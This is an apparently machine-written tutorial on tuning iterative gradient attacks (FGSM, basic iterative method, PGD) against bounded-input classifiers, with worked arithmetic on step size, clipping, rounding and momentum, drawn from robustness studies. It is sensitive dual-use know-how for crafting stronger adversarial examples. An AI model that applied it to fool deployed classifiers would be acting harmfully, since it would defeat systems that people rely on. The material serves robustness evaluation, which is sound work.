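# Step size in iterative adversarial attacks on bounded inputs

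## Bounded inputs and the iterative gradient attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labeled it a gibbon. The pattern moved each pixel value by roughly one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces tampering with classifiers to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of emails, but it was surprising that such small changes could fool deep neural networks.

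People who build models now attack them before anyone else does, partly for security and partly for a statistical reason that holds even where no attacker exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the arithmetic. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A search aimed at failures does not depend on that kind of luck, and a tester learns far more when a determined search finds no failures than when random noise causes none.

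Carlini and colleagues also want the tester to assume that the attacker knows the whole system. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on hiding the design. An attack with full access to the model's architecture and weights is called a white-box attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Full access also lets the tester compute the gradients that iterative gradient attacks need.

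### What the attacker may change

Take a classifier, an input x with correct label y, and a loss function L. The loss is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to drive the loss up:

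maximise L(z, y) over all z such that ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and every coordinate of z lies between 0 and 1.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the problem in this form, with both limits explicit. The tester chooses the perturbation limit ε (epsilon) to keep z so close to x that the true label should not change. The valid range, or box, comes from the data format, in which no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. The tester wants a wrong label, but labels change abruptly and have no useful gradient, so the attack uses the loss as a stand-in.

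The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, the L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses limits of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in L-infinity for the larger images of ImageNet. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) tries L1 limits from 1 to 10. Limits in different norms are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74 and an L1 change of about 96. An L2 limit of 0.5 rules out this change but lets the attacker change a single value by half the valid range.

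The L-infinity limit makes the problem simpler, because each coordinate has its own allowance whatever the others do. The perturbation limit puts zᵢ between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. The valid range puts it between 0 and 1. Both conditions hold exactly when

max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ zᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε).

This is the feasible interval of coordinate i. It is never empty, since it always contains xᵢ. Under an L2 or L1 limit, fixed intervals for each coordinate can't describe the whole allowed set, because the more one coordinate changes, the less the others can change.

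With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 has a feasible interval from 0.4686 to 0.5314, which the valid range does not restrict. A nearly black pixel at 0.01 has a feasible interval from 0 to 0.0414, because subtracting ε would take it below zero. It can rise by 0.0314 but fall by only 0.01. In some datasets, most pixels are lopsided in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is essentially binary, with each pixel either ink or no ink. Nearly every pixel therefore starts at or close to one end of the range and has little or no room to move in one direction.

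### One iteration

Suppose the step size α (alpha) is 2/255, about 0.0078, and follow the same two pixels.

The tester first uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Suppose the gradient is +0.002 for the grey pixel and −0.3 for the dark one. The attack keeps only the signs, +1 and −1, multiplies them by α and adds the result to the input. The grey pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.5078 and the dark one from 0.01 to 0.0022. The attack then clips any coordinate outside its feasible interval to the nearer end, but both pixels are still within their intervals, so neither changes. If the signs stay the same in the second iteration, the grey pixel reaches 0.5157, while the dark pixel falls to −0.0057 and is clipped to 0.

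In one line, the loop is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ), where clip(z) = min{1, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, z}}.

The clip formula comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which uses 255 in place of 1. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as a projection, meaning that it returns the nearest point that satisfies both limits. Many programs clip to the perturbation limit first and then to the valid range, which gives the same result because the two intervals overlap.

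The dark pixel's gradient was 150 times as large as the grey pixel's, yet both moved by the same amount because the L-infinity norm limits each coordinate separately. Over a small step δ, the loss is close to linear and rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where g is the gradient. Each δᵢ can take any value between −α and α regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every coordinate moves the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign. The loss then rises by about α times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. An L2 or L1 limit is shared among the coordinates, so the relative sizes of their gradients affect the best step. Under an L2 limit, the steepest step is the gradient itself, rescaled to length α. Under an L1 limit, the whole step goes to the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|.

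Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why such tiny changes do so much harm. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a sign step of size ε shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε. For 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 9.6. Random signs of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the output by about 0.17, so random noise is a poor test. In logistic regression, which is a linear model, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation the L-infinity limit allows. When the task was to distinguish 3s and 7s, a sign step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

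A deep network is approximately linear only near the current point, so an iterative attack takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each.

### From one step to many

The three classic attacks share the sign step. They differ in how often they take it and where they begin.

| Attack | Starting point | Gradient steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | the original input | 1 | ε |
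| Basic iterative method | the original input | several | small, with a clip after each step |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | a random point within ε of the original | several, often with restarts | small, with a clip after each step |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in 2014, produced the well-known panda example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues extended it into the basic iterative method, which some papers call I-FGSM. They changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and, for a limit of ε levels, took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. At ε = 8 that gives ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

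*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) added the random start and gave the attack its present name, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. Carlini and colleagues regard PGD and the basic iterative method as nearly identical apart from the random start, and advise against running both as if they were independent tests. Because the loss surface has many separate peaks, a tester can use random starts to run PGD from several points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts. The default in *Auto-ART* is 100 steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255.

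Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. The conjecture has little bearing on PGD run with poor settings.

### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

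Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It is usually computed over the whole test set, including images the model misclassifies without an attack. Every adversarial example an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss others, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Every weakness in the attack raises the measured value.

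Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, and six of those nine have an adversarial example within the limit of 8/255. Its true robust accuracy is 30%. A tester runs four steps of 0.5/255 each from the original images, so no pixel can change by more than 2/255, a quarter of the limit. If the attack succeeds on only two of the six vulnerable images, the tester reports a robust accuracy of 70%.

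Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and then attacked it at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. They also point to a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. That figure cannot be a true robust accuracy, because every feasible interval contains the value 0.5 once ε reaches 0.5. An attacker can then turn any image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess.

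In 2020 Croce and Hein checked how common overstated robustness was by re-attacking 49 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. They name the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes in the way people ran PGD. Step size does not explain the whole gap. One CIFAR-10 network in their study kept 89.48% accuracy against a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size but uses cross-entropy. Its accuracy dropped to zero when they switched that attack to a loss aimed at specific wrong labels.

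Defences have improved since then. In Bunzel's count from July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images. Ordinary training still gives almost no protection. Durgule's normally trained network scored 91.61% on clean Fashion-MNIST clothing images, but under PGD at ε = 0.1 it classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly.

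### Bounded inputs other than pixels

The loop does not require an image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the clip with general bounds u_min and u_max in place of 0 and 255, so the feasible interval runs from max(u_min, xᵢ − ε) to min(u_max, xᵢ + ε). Carlini and colleagues consider audio the domain closest to images, since its inputs are also long and mostly continuous. Software commonly stores sound samples as numbers between −1 and 1. Silence is then in the middle of the range, and the lopsided intervals occur at loud peaks, where samples are near −1 or 1.

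Rescaling each column of a data table to run from 0 to 1 gives the inputs bounds. If a column of ages covers 18 to 90, a limit of ε = 0.05 allows a change of up to 3.6 years. An age of 20 can then rise to 23.6 but can fall only to 18, the lower bound. In an income column, the same ε is an amount of money, so using one limit for all columns needs more justification than using one limit for all pixels.

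Many image pipelines standardise inputs by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the valid range becomes −2 to 2, and a perturbation limit ε of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. The step size must also be divided by the standard deviation. A tester who clips standardised values to 0 and 1, or leaves ε in the old units, runs a different attack from the one reported.

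## How far and how finely a fixed step can search

Each iteration of the attack moves a coordinate by at most α, and a clip can shorten that move but never lengthen it. After T iterations, no coordinate lies more than Tα from its starting value. An attack that starts from the original input can therefore use its whole perturbation limit only if

Tα ≥ ε.

A random start can double the distance. PGD may begin with a pixel at xᵢ − ε when the loss is highest at xᵢ + ε, and the pixel then has to cross its whole feasible interval. To guarantee that every coordinate can get to either end, the attack needs

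Tα ≥ 2ε.

The valid range sometimes relaxes this second condition. A pixel whose original value is 0 has a feasible interval only ε wide, so Tα ≥ ε is enough from any starting point inside it. Both conditions also hold under an L2 limit, where α is the length of the step.

A tester can calculate how much missing the second condition weakens an attack. If the loss rises linearly, the valid range does not cut the interval, and the step size is ε/T, an attack that starts from the original input moves every coordinate exactly to its best value. A uniformly random start, which testers add to make PGD stronger, weakens it here because half the coordinates begin on the wrong side and stop short. On average, a coordinate ends 0.75ε from its original value, so the attack gains three quarters of the possible rise in loss.

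### Common settings against the rule

| Setting | Distance covered (Tα) | Reaches the limit from the original? | From any random start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = ε/T | ε | yes, with no step to spare | no |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε up to 16 levels | 1.25ε | yes | no |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST: 40 steps of 0.01, ε = 0.3 | 1.33ε | yes | only where the valid range shortens the interval |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10: 7 steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 | 1.75ε | yes | nearly |
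| α = 2.5ε/T | 2.5ε | yes | yes |
| Durgule: 20 steps of ε/4 | 5ε | yes | yes |
| *Auto-ART* default: 100 steps of 2/255, ε = 8/255 | 25ε | yes | yes |

The setting α = ε/T meets the first condition exactly, so a coordinate reaches the limit only if its gradient has the same sign at all T steps. If the sign is wrong at one step, that step cancels another, and with ten steps the coordinate ends 20% short of the limit.

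Kurakin and colleagues used enough iterations to cover a distance of 1.25ε for limits up to ε = 16 levels, and ε + 4 levels for larger limits. They used no random start, so only the first condition mattered.

The factor of 2.5 comes from Mądry and colleagues, who used it with 100 steps when they tested their networks at many limits. They wanted the attack to be able to reach the boundary from any starting point inside the limit and still move along it. In the worst case, crossing from one side to the other takes 80 of the 100 steps, which leaves 20 for moving along the boundary.

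Their seven-step CIFAR-10 attack can move a pixel by slightly less than 2ε in total, but this explains little of the 4.2 percentage points by which the twenty-step version beat it. For a mid-grey pixel, only one random start in eight is too far from the opposite end of the allowed range to reach it, and the shortfall is at most two brightness levels. Most of the benefit of the extra steps must have another source, such as the chance to correct earlier moves.

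A coordinate moves the full distance Tα only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign flipped at random, most moves would cancel and the typical net distance would be α√T, which is a quarter of ε for 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. Real attacks fall between these extremes, depending on the model. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) on two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. A setting that only just satisfies the reach rule is probably too weak against a network like the second.

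### An iterative attack weaker than a single step

PGD with ten steps should be a stronger attack than FGSM, but in an earlier paper Rajhans and Khawarev found it weaker against small neural networks for cybersecurity data. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), they investigate why by rerunning PGD with five step sizes. One of their datasets is UNSW-NB15, a collection of network traffic records with 43 numeric features, which they rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They varied the perturbation limit from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the model's accuracy over that range, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

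| Attack | Distance covered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 71.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

PGD overtakes FGSM between α = 0.02 and α = 0.05. Ten steps first cover the largest limit, 0.3, at α = 0.03, so the crossover matches the reach rule. The smallest step barely lowers the model's accuracy, which is about 77% without an attack. Once the attack can cover the full distance, doubling the step from 0.05 to 0.10 strengthens it by only half a percentage point.

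Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently. They argue that at a small limit such as ε = 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot and repeated clipping keeps the attack from ever reaching the boundary. At ε = 0.3, they say, ten steps of 0.01 add up to the limit and PGD recovers the strength of FGSM.

Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, a third of the largest limit. At the small limit of 0.033, a feature with a steady gradient reaches 0.03 in three steps, and the fourth step is clipped to the limit. PGD with this step size therefore can't reach the large limits, but it easily reaches the small ones. Averaged over the whole range of limits, it can change a feature by at most about 0.083, while FGSM changes it by 0.15.

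They also describe the effect as specific to tabular data rescaled in this way, but the reach rule does not depend on the kind of data. Their recommendation, α = ε/T for each limit, would fix the worst of the shortfall, but the attack would still need every step to reach the limit. At ε = 0.3 it gives α = 0.03, which is smaller than both of the step sizes that beat FGSM in their table.

### The grid of reachable points

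Larger steps let an attack move farther, but they make its search coarser. A sign step always has the same length α, so a coordinate that starts at xᵢ can only reach xᵢ ± α, xᵢ ± 2α and so on until it meets a bound. If the best value lies between two of these points, the attack skips it.

In a one-pixel example with a limit of ε = 8 brightness levels, the loss peaks at a change of +7 and falls on both sides. With α = 1, the change reaches +7 after seven steps and stays there because the gradient is zero. With α = 3, the change goes to +3 and then +6. The gradient still points upward, so the next step would reach +9, but clipping limits it to +8. That is above the peak, so the next step goes back to +5, and the change then alternates between +8 and +5 until the attack ends.

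| Steps taken | α = 1: change (error) | α = 3: change (error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (5) | 6 (1) |
| 3 | 3 (4) | 8 (1) |
| 4 | 4 (3) | 5 (2) |
| 7 | 7 (0) | 8 (1) |
| 10 | 7 (0) | 5 (2) |
| 11 | 7 (0) | 8 (1) |

With two steps, the larger step size is far better, but from the sixth step on, the smaller one is never worse. The last rows also show that with α = 3, the final error depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Near a smooth peak, the loss falls off roughly with the square of the error, so an error of 2 lowers the loss about four times as much as an error of 1.

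α = 1 would have the same trouble on a smaller scale if the peak were at 6.5, because the pixel would alternate between 6 and 7. In general, a coordinate that has crossed its peak keeps stepping back and forth over it, and its last position can be almost a full α away. Keeping the best iterate instead of the last one solves this for a single pixel. An image has thousands of pixels, and at any given step some of them are on their better side while others are on their worse one.

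The grid does no harm along a coordinate where the loss keeps rising to the end of the feasible interval, because clipping puts the coordinate exactly on that end whatever the step size. When the loss is nearly linear, this is true of every coordinate. A random start also helps a little, because it shifts each coordinate's grid by a different amount, so each restart tries a different set of points.

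Experiments can show how these two effects balance on real networks. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) tuned PGD to compare it with their own attack, which has no step size. They ran 150 iterations with steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, and plotted the best of ten random starts for each step size. On average, ε/10 did best under L-infinity limits, ε/4 under L2 and ε/2 under L1.

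Even the smallest of these steps covers exactly 2ε in 150 iterations, so they all satisfy the rule for reach. The L-infinity comparison therefore mainly concerns how finely the attack can search and how quickly it can change direction. The best-performing step, ε/10, is in the middle of the range, as expected from the trade-off.

Tuning helped less in the other norms. Croce and Hein compared PGD, with these step sizes and 100 restarts, against several other attacks. On average, the networks' robust accuracy under PGD was 1.85 percentage points higher than under the best attack for L-infinity limits, 9.51 points higher for L2 and 20.35 points higher for L1. These figures are averages over networks from 2020, so ε/10 is only a sensible first try for a long L-infinity attack. Five iterations with that step size would cover only half the limit.

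### Rounding to 8 bits

At ε = 8/255, a step of ε/10 is 0.8 of a brightness level. Saving the picture in an ordinary image file rounds each value to the nearest whole level, so a pixel that has moved by less than half a level returns to its original value.

The effect of rounding on the attack depends on when it happens. If the attack rounds after every iteration, a step smaller than half a level never changes the image, however many iterations follow. If it keeps fractional values and rounds once at the end, only the total change matters, so ten steps of 0.8 levels can add up to eight levels. Steps much smaller than one level can still help the attack follow a curving gradient, but they don't increase the number of values a pixel can take in the final image. Under a limit of eight levels, a saved pixel has at most 17 possible values, spaced one level apart, which is also the step size Kurakin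 and colleagues used.

Rounding can also push a change past the perturbation limit. With ε = 0.03, which is 7.65 levels, a pixel at the limit rounds to a change of eight levels, so the saved image is outside the allowed set.

*Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) presents rounding as a defence, because rounding an input to its grid removes any L-infinity change smaller than half the grid spacing. For inputs that can only be 0 or 1, half the spacing is 0.5. With rounding, accuracy on these inputs under FGSM stayed exactly at its clean value up to ε = 0.3 and dropped sharply at ε = 0.5. On 8-bit images, rounding would remove only changes smaller than 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

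Rounding does sometimes erase optimised changes. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures, altering each picture to shift the model's confidence without changing its answer. They saved every result as an 8-bit image. Of 120,000 results, 7,370 were identical to the original picture. In 328 of these, the search had found nothing usable. In the other 7,042, or 5.9% of all results, rounding had erased the optimised changes.

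Small steps probably don't explain why the changes disappeared when the images were saved. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 15 steps of 2/255, each of which moves a pixel by two whole levels. Steps may have cancelled one another, or the search may have selected a point close to the original because it kept only versions that preserved the answer. Either way, a tester who scored the images before saving them would have counted changes that were missing from the files.

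### What the path of an attack reveals

Recording the loss at every iteration can help reveal a poor setting. If the loss is still rising at the last iteration, the steps were too few or too small, and a larger T or α should make the attack stronger. A loss that has levelled off is harder to interpret. In the example with the peak at 7, the larger step stops making progress after its third iteration while still one or two levels from the best value.

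Durgule recorded such paths for 3,000 correctly classified images per network, at ε = 0.1 and with one random start each. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which Durgule takes as a sign that 20 steps were enough. That holds for steps of ε/4 from those starts, but a finer step or another start might have reached a higher loss. Rerunning the attack with α halved and T doubled would test the finer step directly.

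The study's main result concerns the two adversarially trained networks, whose average final losses were close (0.388 and 0.440) even though one kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24% under attack at ε = 0.2. Durgule concludes that the shape of the loss path is a poor guide to robustness. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the loss paths come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracy (73.0% and 75.3%) and one would expect similar paths.

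The number of steps before an image is first misclassified separated the networks better. The normally trained network usually failed at the first step, the one trained at ε = 0.1 failed at many different steps, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 often still classified the image correctly after all twenty. This measure also depends on the step size α. A failure at step 4 means a change of at most ε from the starting point when α = ε/4, but at most 0.4ε when α = ε/10. The counts are therefore comparable only between attacks with the same step size.

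### A defence that depended on the attack's settings

In 2018, whether a family of defences appeared to work depended on the attack settings. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits, the class scores before conversion into probabilities, to pairs of images. When each pair consisted of an image and its adversarial version, accuracy on ImageNet under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. Two variants took less computation because they needed no adversarial examples during training: clean logit pairing, which pairs unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

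In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) retrained the variants that take less compute to train and attacked them with different settings. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a perturbation limit of 76.5, they began with the usual 40 steps of 2.55. After searching over step sizes and iteration counts, they switched to 200 steps of 50, first with one random start and then with 10,000. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

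| Network | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The new step size and iteration count lowered the logit-squeezing network's accuracy under attack by 31.6 percentage points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by about seven points in total, so most of its robustness was real.

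The reach rule explains only a small part of this. The usual setting covers 102 levels, less than the 153 that a mid-grey pixel might need. But most MNIST pixels are at or near 0 or 255, where the feasible interval is about 76.5 levels wide, so 102 is enough to cross it. Fineness doesn't explain it, because the successful step was extremely coarse. Once a black pixel has reached either end of its interval, steps of 50 can move it to only four values: 0, 26.5, 50 and 76.5.

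Small steps could not leave a poor local peak. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing had filled the surface with separate peaks. An attack with small steps climbs the nearest peak and stays there, while a step of 50 can land beyond it. For some images the attack worked from only a few of the 10,000 starts. Mądry and colleagues had found that final losses clustered tightly on their own networks. With logit pairing the losses no longer did so, but the adversarial examples remained.

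The results on colour images agree. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, a network trained with logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy under ten steps of 2/255, 7.0% under 400 steps of 4/255, and 1.7% when 100 restarts were added. Under the same three settings, a network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, kept 31.8%, 10.0% and 3.6% against an attack targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size α and the number of steps T together, so the drop from the first figure to the second can't be attributed to step size alone.

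They recommend a search over both settings followed by many restarts. The restarts require much more computation than the search. For one image, 10,000 runs of 200 steps can take two million gradient computations, compared with 40 for the usual attack. Searching over α multiplies the computation only by the number of values tried, and Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step and shrinks it as it runs, makes most of that search unnecessary.

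## What clipping does to a step

Large steps take an attack to the edge of the allowed set within a few iterations, after which clipping cuts off part of nearly every step. Sometimes this does not weaken the attack. Clipping can shorten a step, change its direction, change the values between which a coordinate alternates, or leave the optimiser with a record of steps that were never applied.

### Lost movement

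Suppose a pixel may change by at most 8 brightness levels, the step size α is 3, and the gradient always points upward. The pixel moves by 3, 3 and 2 levels, and clipping then keeps it at the limit. Over ten steps it moves 8 levels instead of 30. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the pixel already has the best value it may take. The later steps don't waste computation while other pixels are still moving, since each gradient computation covers the whole image. Once nearly every pixel is at its limit, computing more gradients does little to improve the attack.

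How far a step moves the image matters more when the attack has only one step. Adversarial training needs a fresh attack on every training image, so some methods save time by adding random noise to the image, taking a single sign step and clipping the total change to ε. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε and the step size is ε, clipping shortens the step for every pixel whose noise is already in the direction of the step, and the average pixel moves by 0.75ε. If the noise range is twice as wide, the step moves the average pixel only 0.5ε from where the clipped noise alone would have put it, and a quarter of the pixels don't move.

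In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) compared the final perturbation with the noise alone and found that clipping shrinks the contribution of the gradient step, so the training images are closer to plain noisy images. At ε = 8/255, networks trained with clipping were less robust than networks trained without it, and the gap widened as the noise grew. Their method uses noise of up to 2ε and does not clip around the original image.

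An unclipped training image can differ from the original by up to 3ε, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of movement lost to clipping. The larger change is unlikely to explain the result on its own, because De Jorge and colleagues report that other training methods gain nothing from simply using stronger attacks. Robustness tests can't leave out clipping in the same way, since an example outside the perturbation limit doesn't count.

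### Changed direction

If a point starts at the centre of a box that allows each of its two coordinates to change by at most 1, clipping turns a raw gradient step of (10, 1) into (1, 1). This changes the step's direction by about 39 degrees and removes the information that the first coordinate mattered ten times as much as the second.

For a linear loss, clipping to (1, 1) is optimal. The loss rises by 10 for each unit of the first coordinate and by 1 for each unit of the second, so (1, 1) raises it by 11, the most possible within the box. Shrinking the whole step until it fits would preserve its direction but give (1, 0.1), which raises the loss by only 10.1.

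The lost ratio can matter when the gradient changes later. Suppose the gradient at (1, 1) is (−2, −2). Adding it to the clipped position gives (−1, −1), so a moderate gradient has reversed the effect of a much larger one on the first coordinate.

A sign step discards the relative magnitudes of the gradient's components before clipping, so clipping cannot distort them. Clipping can still change the step's direction. If the first coordinate is already at its upper bound, a sign step of (α, α) becomes (0, α).

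### Cycling

In the earlier example, where the pixel's best value was +7, the limit was 8 and α = 3, the attack ended up alternating between 5 and 8. The pixel would cycle even without the limit. The table also shows the path of a pixel that a random start has moved to 0.7.

| Step | From 0, no bound | From 0, bound at 8 | From 0.7, no bound | From 0.7, bound at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
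| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 9.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 9.7 | 8 |

Starting from 0, the pixel ends up 1 or 2 levels from the peak with or without the bound. Starting from 0.7, it would return to within 0.3 of the peak at every other step if there were no bound. With the bound, it reaches 6.7 once and then never gets closer than 1 level again. The first clip removes the offset from the random start, because the pixel's later positions are all whole steps from the bound it touched.

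The cycle comes from the fixed length of the sign step. Since sign(g) equals g/|g|, a sign step of α is a gradient step with a step size of α/|g|, which grows as the gradient shrinks near a peak. A raw gradient step gets shorter as the gradient shrinks. If the loss is −½(z − 7)², the gradient is 7 − z, and a step of half the gradient takes the pixel from 0 to 3.5, 5.25, 6.125 and so on, halving its distance from the peak at 7 each time.

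*Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity to rewrite the basic iterative method as a form of AdaGrad, an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step by its past gradients. If the history contains only the current gradient, this reduces to the sign step. The paper leaves open whether the resulting method converges. In 2025, Tao and colleagues stated that this rule can fail to converge even on convex problems, where ordinary projected gradient methods have convergence guarantees.

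### Stale momentum

Some attacks follow a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), each iteration multiplies the total by a decay factor μ, adds the new gradient divided by its L1 norm, and takes a sign step in the direction of the total. This steadies the direction and helps the attack get past poor local maxima. However, the total still includes gradients from iterations in which clipping kept the pixel from moving.

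Suppose μ is 1, α is 4, the limit is 8 levels, and each gradient raises or lowers a pixel's total by 1. The first two of five upward gradients move the pixel to 4 and then to 8, where it stays while its total climbs to 5. Changes elsewhere in the image then reverse this pixel's gradient. The next five gradients point downward but only bring the total back to 0, so the pixel is still at 8 after ten steps. If the total had counted only the two gradients that moved the pixel, the third downward gradient would have pulled it off the limit.

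The classical heavy-ball method avoids the problem by adding a multiple of the last actual move, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, where both positions are taken after projection. This difference is zero for a pixel that has stayed at a bound, so the first reversed gradient moves the pixel. Tao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of momentum are equivalent only without constraints. Auto-PGD's momentum, like the heavy-ball method's, uses actual moves. In the formula given by *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Auto-PGD adds 0.75 times the new projected step to 0.25 times the last actual move, applies the sum to the current position, and projects again.

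Dong and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by their choice of step size. They started from the original image and set α = ε/T, so no pixel could pass the perturbation limit, and only the valid range could cut a step short. A tester who keeps their momentum term but raises α so that the attack can move pixels further brings back the stale total.

### The case for clipping

Under an L-infinity limit, the allowed set is a box, so each coordinate has its own allowed interval. The squared distance from a point v to a candidate z is the sum of (zᵢ − vᵢ)² over all coordinates. Each term involves only one coordinate, so moving every coordinate of v to the nearest value in its interval gives the nearest point in the box. Clipping does this, so it is an exact projection, and it takes almost no compute. Under L1 and L2 limits, enforcing the perturbation limit and then clipping to the valid range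 is generally not an exact projection.

Clipping is an exact projection onto a convex set, so it never increases the distance between two points. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) applies this to one attack step. The current point is already allowed, so projection leaves it in place, and its distance to the projected new point is at most the length of the attempted step. If the gradient is g and the attempted step has L2 length at most α, the loss can rise by at most α‖g‖ + Kα²/2, where K bounds how fast the gradient changes.

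When a plain gradient or sign step starts inside the box, clipping can shorten or cancel a coordinate's move but cannot reverse it. To first order, the change in loss is the sum over coordinates of the gradient times the move, and no term in that sum is negative. The attack stops only where every coordinate with a non-zero gradient is at a bound and its gradient points outward. No small allowed change from such a point raises the loss to first order, so stopping there is correct.

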